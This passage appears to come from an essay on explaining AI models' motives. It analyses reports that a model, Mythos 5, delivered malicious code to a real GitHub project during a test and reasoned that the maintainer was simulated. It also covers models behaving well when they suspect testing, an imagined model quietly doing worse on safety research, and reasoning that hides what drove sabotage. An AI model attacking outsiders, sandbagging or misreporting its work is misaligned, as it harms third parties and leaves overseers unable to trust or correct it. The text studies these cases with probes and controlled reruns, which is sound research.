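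Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which a push towards completing the task influenced its conclusions about the maintainer. They identified 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. For instance, the model inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, though a person who used such assistants would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation.

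They also stress that every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. Because the maintainer was real, there were good arguments for that conclusion, and anyone arguing the opposite would probably need bad ones. A stronger test would use a case in which the model could finish its task only if somebody were real, and check whether its mistakes then favored that conclusion. A better sign of motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

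Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic also replayed the incident from a particular point with different models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0–13% of theirs. This counts against blaming the attack on the situation alone, since the other models rarely or never began it in the same situation.

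XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that recognizing the harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. AISI's additions entered the summary late, when the model was about to submit the code, so the same information might have had more effect an hour earlier.

### The same restraint for different reasons

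Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises that offered a similar temptation. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the most common kind of reason in its written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
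|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same record in the middle column. An observer who had only that record would expect both to behave the same way in future. But if their stated reasons are the real ones, GPT-5.5 is more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack once attacking becomes easier.

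Opus 5.5's restraint could have more than one motive. Anthropic's newer models may respect the limits of a task, or they may behave well when they think someone is checking. They suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits better training for the restraint, while AISI cannot rule out awareness of being tested as a cause. Rerunning the scenario is a poor way to decide between these explanations, because every rerun is another test and models can notice this. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

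### An imagined case of covertly poor work

In the shutdown and AISI cases, investigators knew what the model had done and disagreed about why. In other cases they would first have to establish that a model was doing anything unusual. Suppose a company suspects its model does worse work on AI safety research than it could. Staff give it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable, and the model completes noticeably less of the safety version.

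This comparison would make both inability and a general reluctance to work hard unlikely explanations, since either should lower the two scores by similar amounts. Something about the framing must have mattered, but "safety research" differs from "capabilities research" in many ways at once, including what the results are for and what people have written about such work.

Suppose the model also works worst on the tasks it expresses ethical doubts about. Such doubts may be reasonable if a task is to teach other models to evade monitors, and they would explain why the model might not want to help. But the model could have the doubts and work badly for some other reason, like Davidson's man who exercised only to keep a friend company. Training might have made safety tasks trigger both the doubts and the poor work, without either causing the other. To test this, researchers could keep the safety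 framing but remove the grounds for doubt, perhaps by explaining who would use the results and under what controls, then see whether the performance gap closed.

Even if the doubts did motivate the model, they would explain only why it did less, not why it did so silently, since someone who thinks a job is wrong can refuse it openly. The model might have learned that refusals get poor ratings, or it might be trying to stop the research without anyone noticing. The second possibility should worry its developers much more.

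The company might find out when in training the gap appeared by testing earlier versions of the model. That would narrow the search for a cause but still leave several possible. Similarly, we could learn that Ana began walking to the farther café last winter and still not know whether the reason was a promise, a quarrel or a new habit.

### Whether the written reasoning is what drove the answer

The investigations of the shutdown tests and of the attack both depend heavily on what models write. Many models work through a task in writing before they answer or act, producing a chain of thought that users may not see. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify this material, since it comes from the model under investigation, but say they could not have understood the incident without it.

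*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a test of whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that favoured one of the answers, and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also left out the position of the stockings, but each shopper chose only once, whereas the researchers could see what the same model answered without the hint.

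A consideration may therefore have driven the answer even if it is missing from the reasoning. Reading a chain of thought can suggest a motive, and sometimes reveals one that the model conceals elsewhere, but it cannot rule a motive out. The chain of thought is probably more reliable when a problem takes many steps than when the model can just take a hint, because a model that cannot solve the problem without writing the steps down has to use what it has written.

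A 2026 test by UK AISI compared models' chain of thought with what they told their users. The researchers gave models a history that already contained reasoning about sabotage and examined the cases in which they continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, presented its work in a way that didn't match its reasoning in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. AISI does not know why. The test can expose a misleading report to a user, but it only compares two texts, so it does not establish that the more candid one describes what caused the sabotage.

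Motivated reasoning is a different problem, because a model's private reasoning may be as misleading as its public statements. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 appeared to think it was not attacking anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason. Claude had better grounds for such a belief in incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, because its instructions described a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The words "this is only a simulation" could therefore express an honest mistake or an excuse, and the chain of thought alone does not show which.

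### Looking for motives inside the network

In a case like Davidson's poisoner, only evidence from inside the agent could show which wish led to the act. Interpretability researchers look for that kind of evidence in AI systems by explaining a network's behavior in terms of its internal mechanisms. Much of their work identifies concepts, for example by finding a pattern of activity that occurs when the text is about cats. Chalmers argues that explaining what a system does also requires propositional interpretability, or finding out which propositions the system represents and what attitude it takes to each.

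Suppose researchers find that the concepts "maintainer" and "real" are both active in Mythos 5 during the attack. The model might be representing that the maintainer is real or that he or she is not. Even if researchers could establish that the model was representing the maintainer as real, it might believe this, want it to be true, or only be supposing it to see what would follow.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of achieving it, then the goal of making that move. He also proposes "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. In the dispute about Mythos 5, such a log would link the model's judgement that the maintainer was simulated only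 to evidence if the model had made an honest mistake, but also to the goal of finishing the task if it had engaged in motivated reasoning. An entry for that goal would still not show what, if anything, made finishing worthwhile to the model.

Nobody can yet produce such a log, but some existing methods recover single propositions. In one of them, probing, researchers train a simple classifier to recognize from a network's activity whether something is the case. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues probed a network that played the board game Othello and could tell whether there was a black tile on a given square. A classifier may pick up a correlation that the network doesn't use, so researchers also change the activity. When Li's team changed it from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is again a rerun with one thing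 changed, but the change is inside the network and the board stays the same.

A similar experiment might settle whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as a real person. Researchers could train a probe on cases where a model plainly treats somebody as real, then apply it to the moments before the attack. If the probe found the same pattern there and strengthening it made no difference, a false belief that the maintainer wasn't real would be a very poor explanation of the attack. If the pattern was absent and adding it stopped the attack, its absence would look like an important part of the cause.

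Other results give reason for caution. Kevin Meng and colleagues located the activity most important to a model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and altered the network so that it answered "Rome". The altered model would also advise someone to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers notes that when a text began with Rome having a tower and left the tower's name blank, such a model did not fill in "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers had changed something narrower than an ordinary human belief.

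These methods leave a further gap in explaining motives because, as Chalmers observes, they deal mostly with belief and knowledge and hardly at all with goals. Researchers also choose in advance which propositions to test for. For example, a probe for "this person is real" would not reveal that the model was imitating a character from a crime novel, just as participants in the maze experiments could not choose a goal that was missing from the list.

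Chalmers describes one attempt to rely less on a list. In 2024 Feng and colleagues trained one probe to pick out people's names, another to pick out countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. Together the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each proposition. Chalmers finds this suggestive but still far from open-ended.

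A program that could translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences might reveal a motive that no researcher had thought of. But the program might instead supply whatever motive usually goes with such an act, as people often do when they explain their own choices. If it translated Mythos 5's activity as "the maintainer is probably fake, so carry on", researchers would still have to test this explanation by suppressing the activity behind those words and seeing whether the attack stopped.
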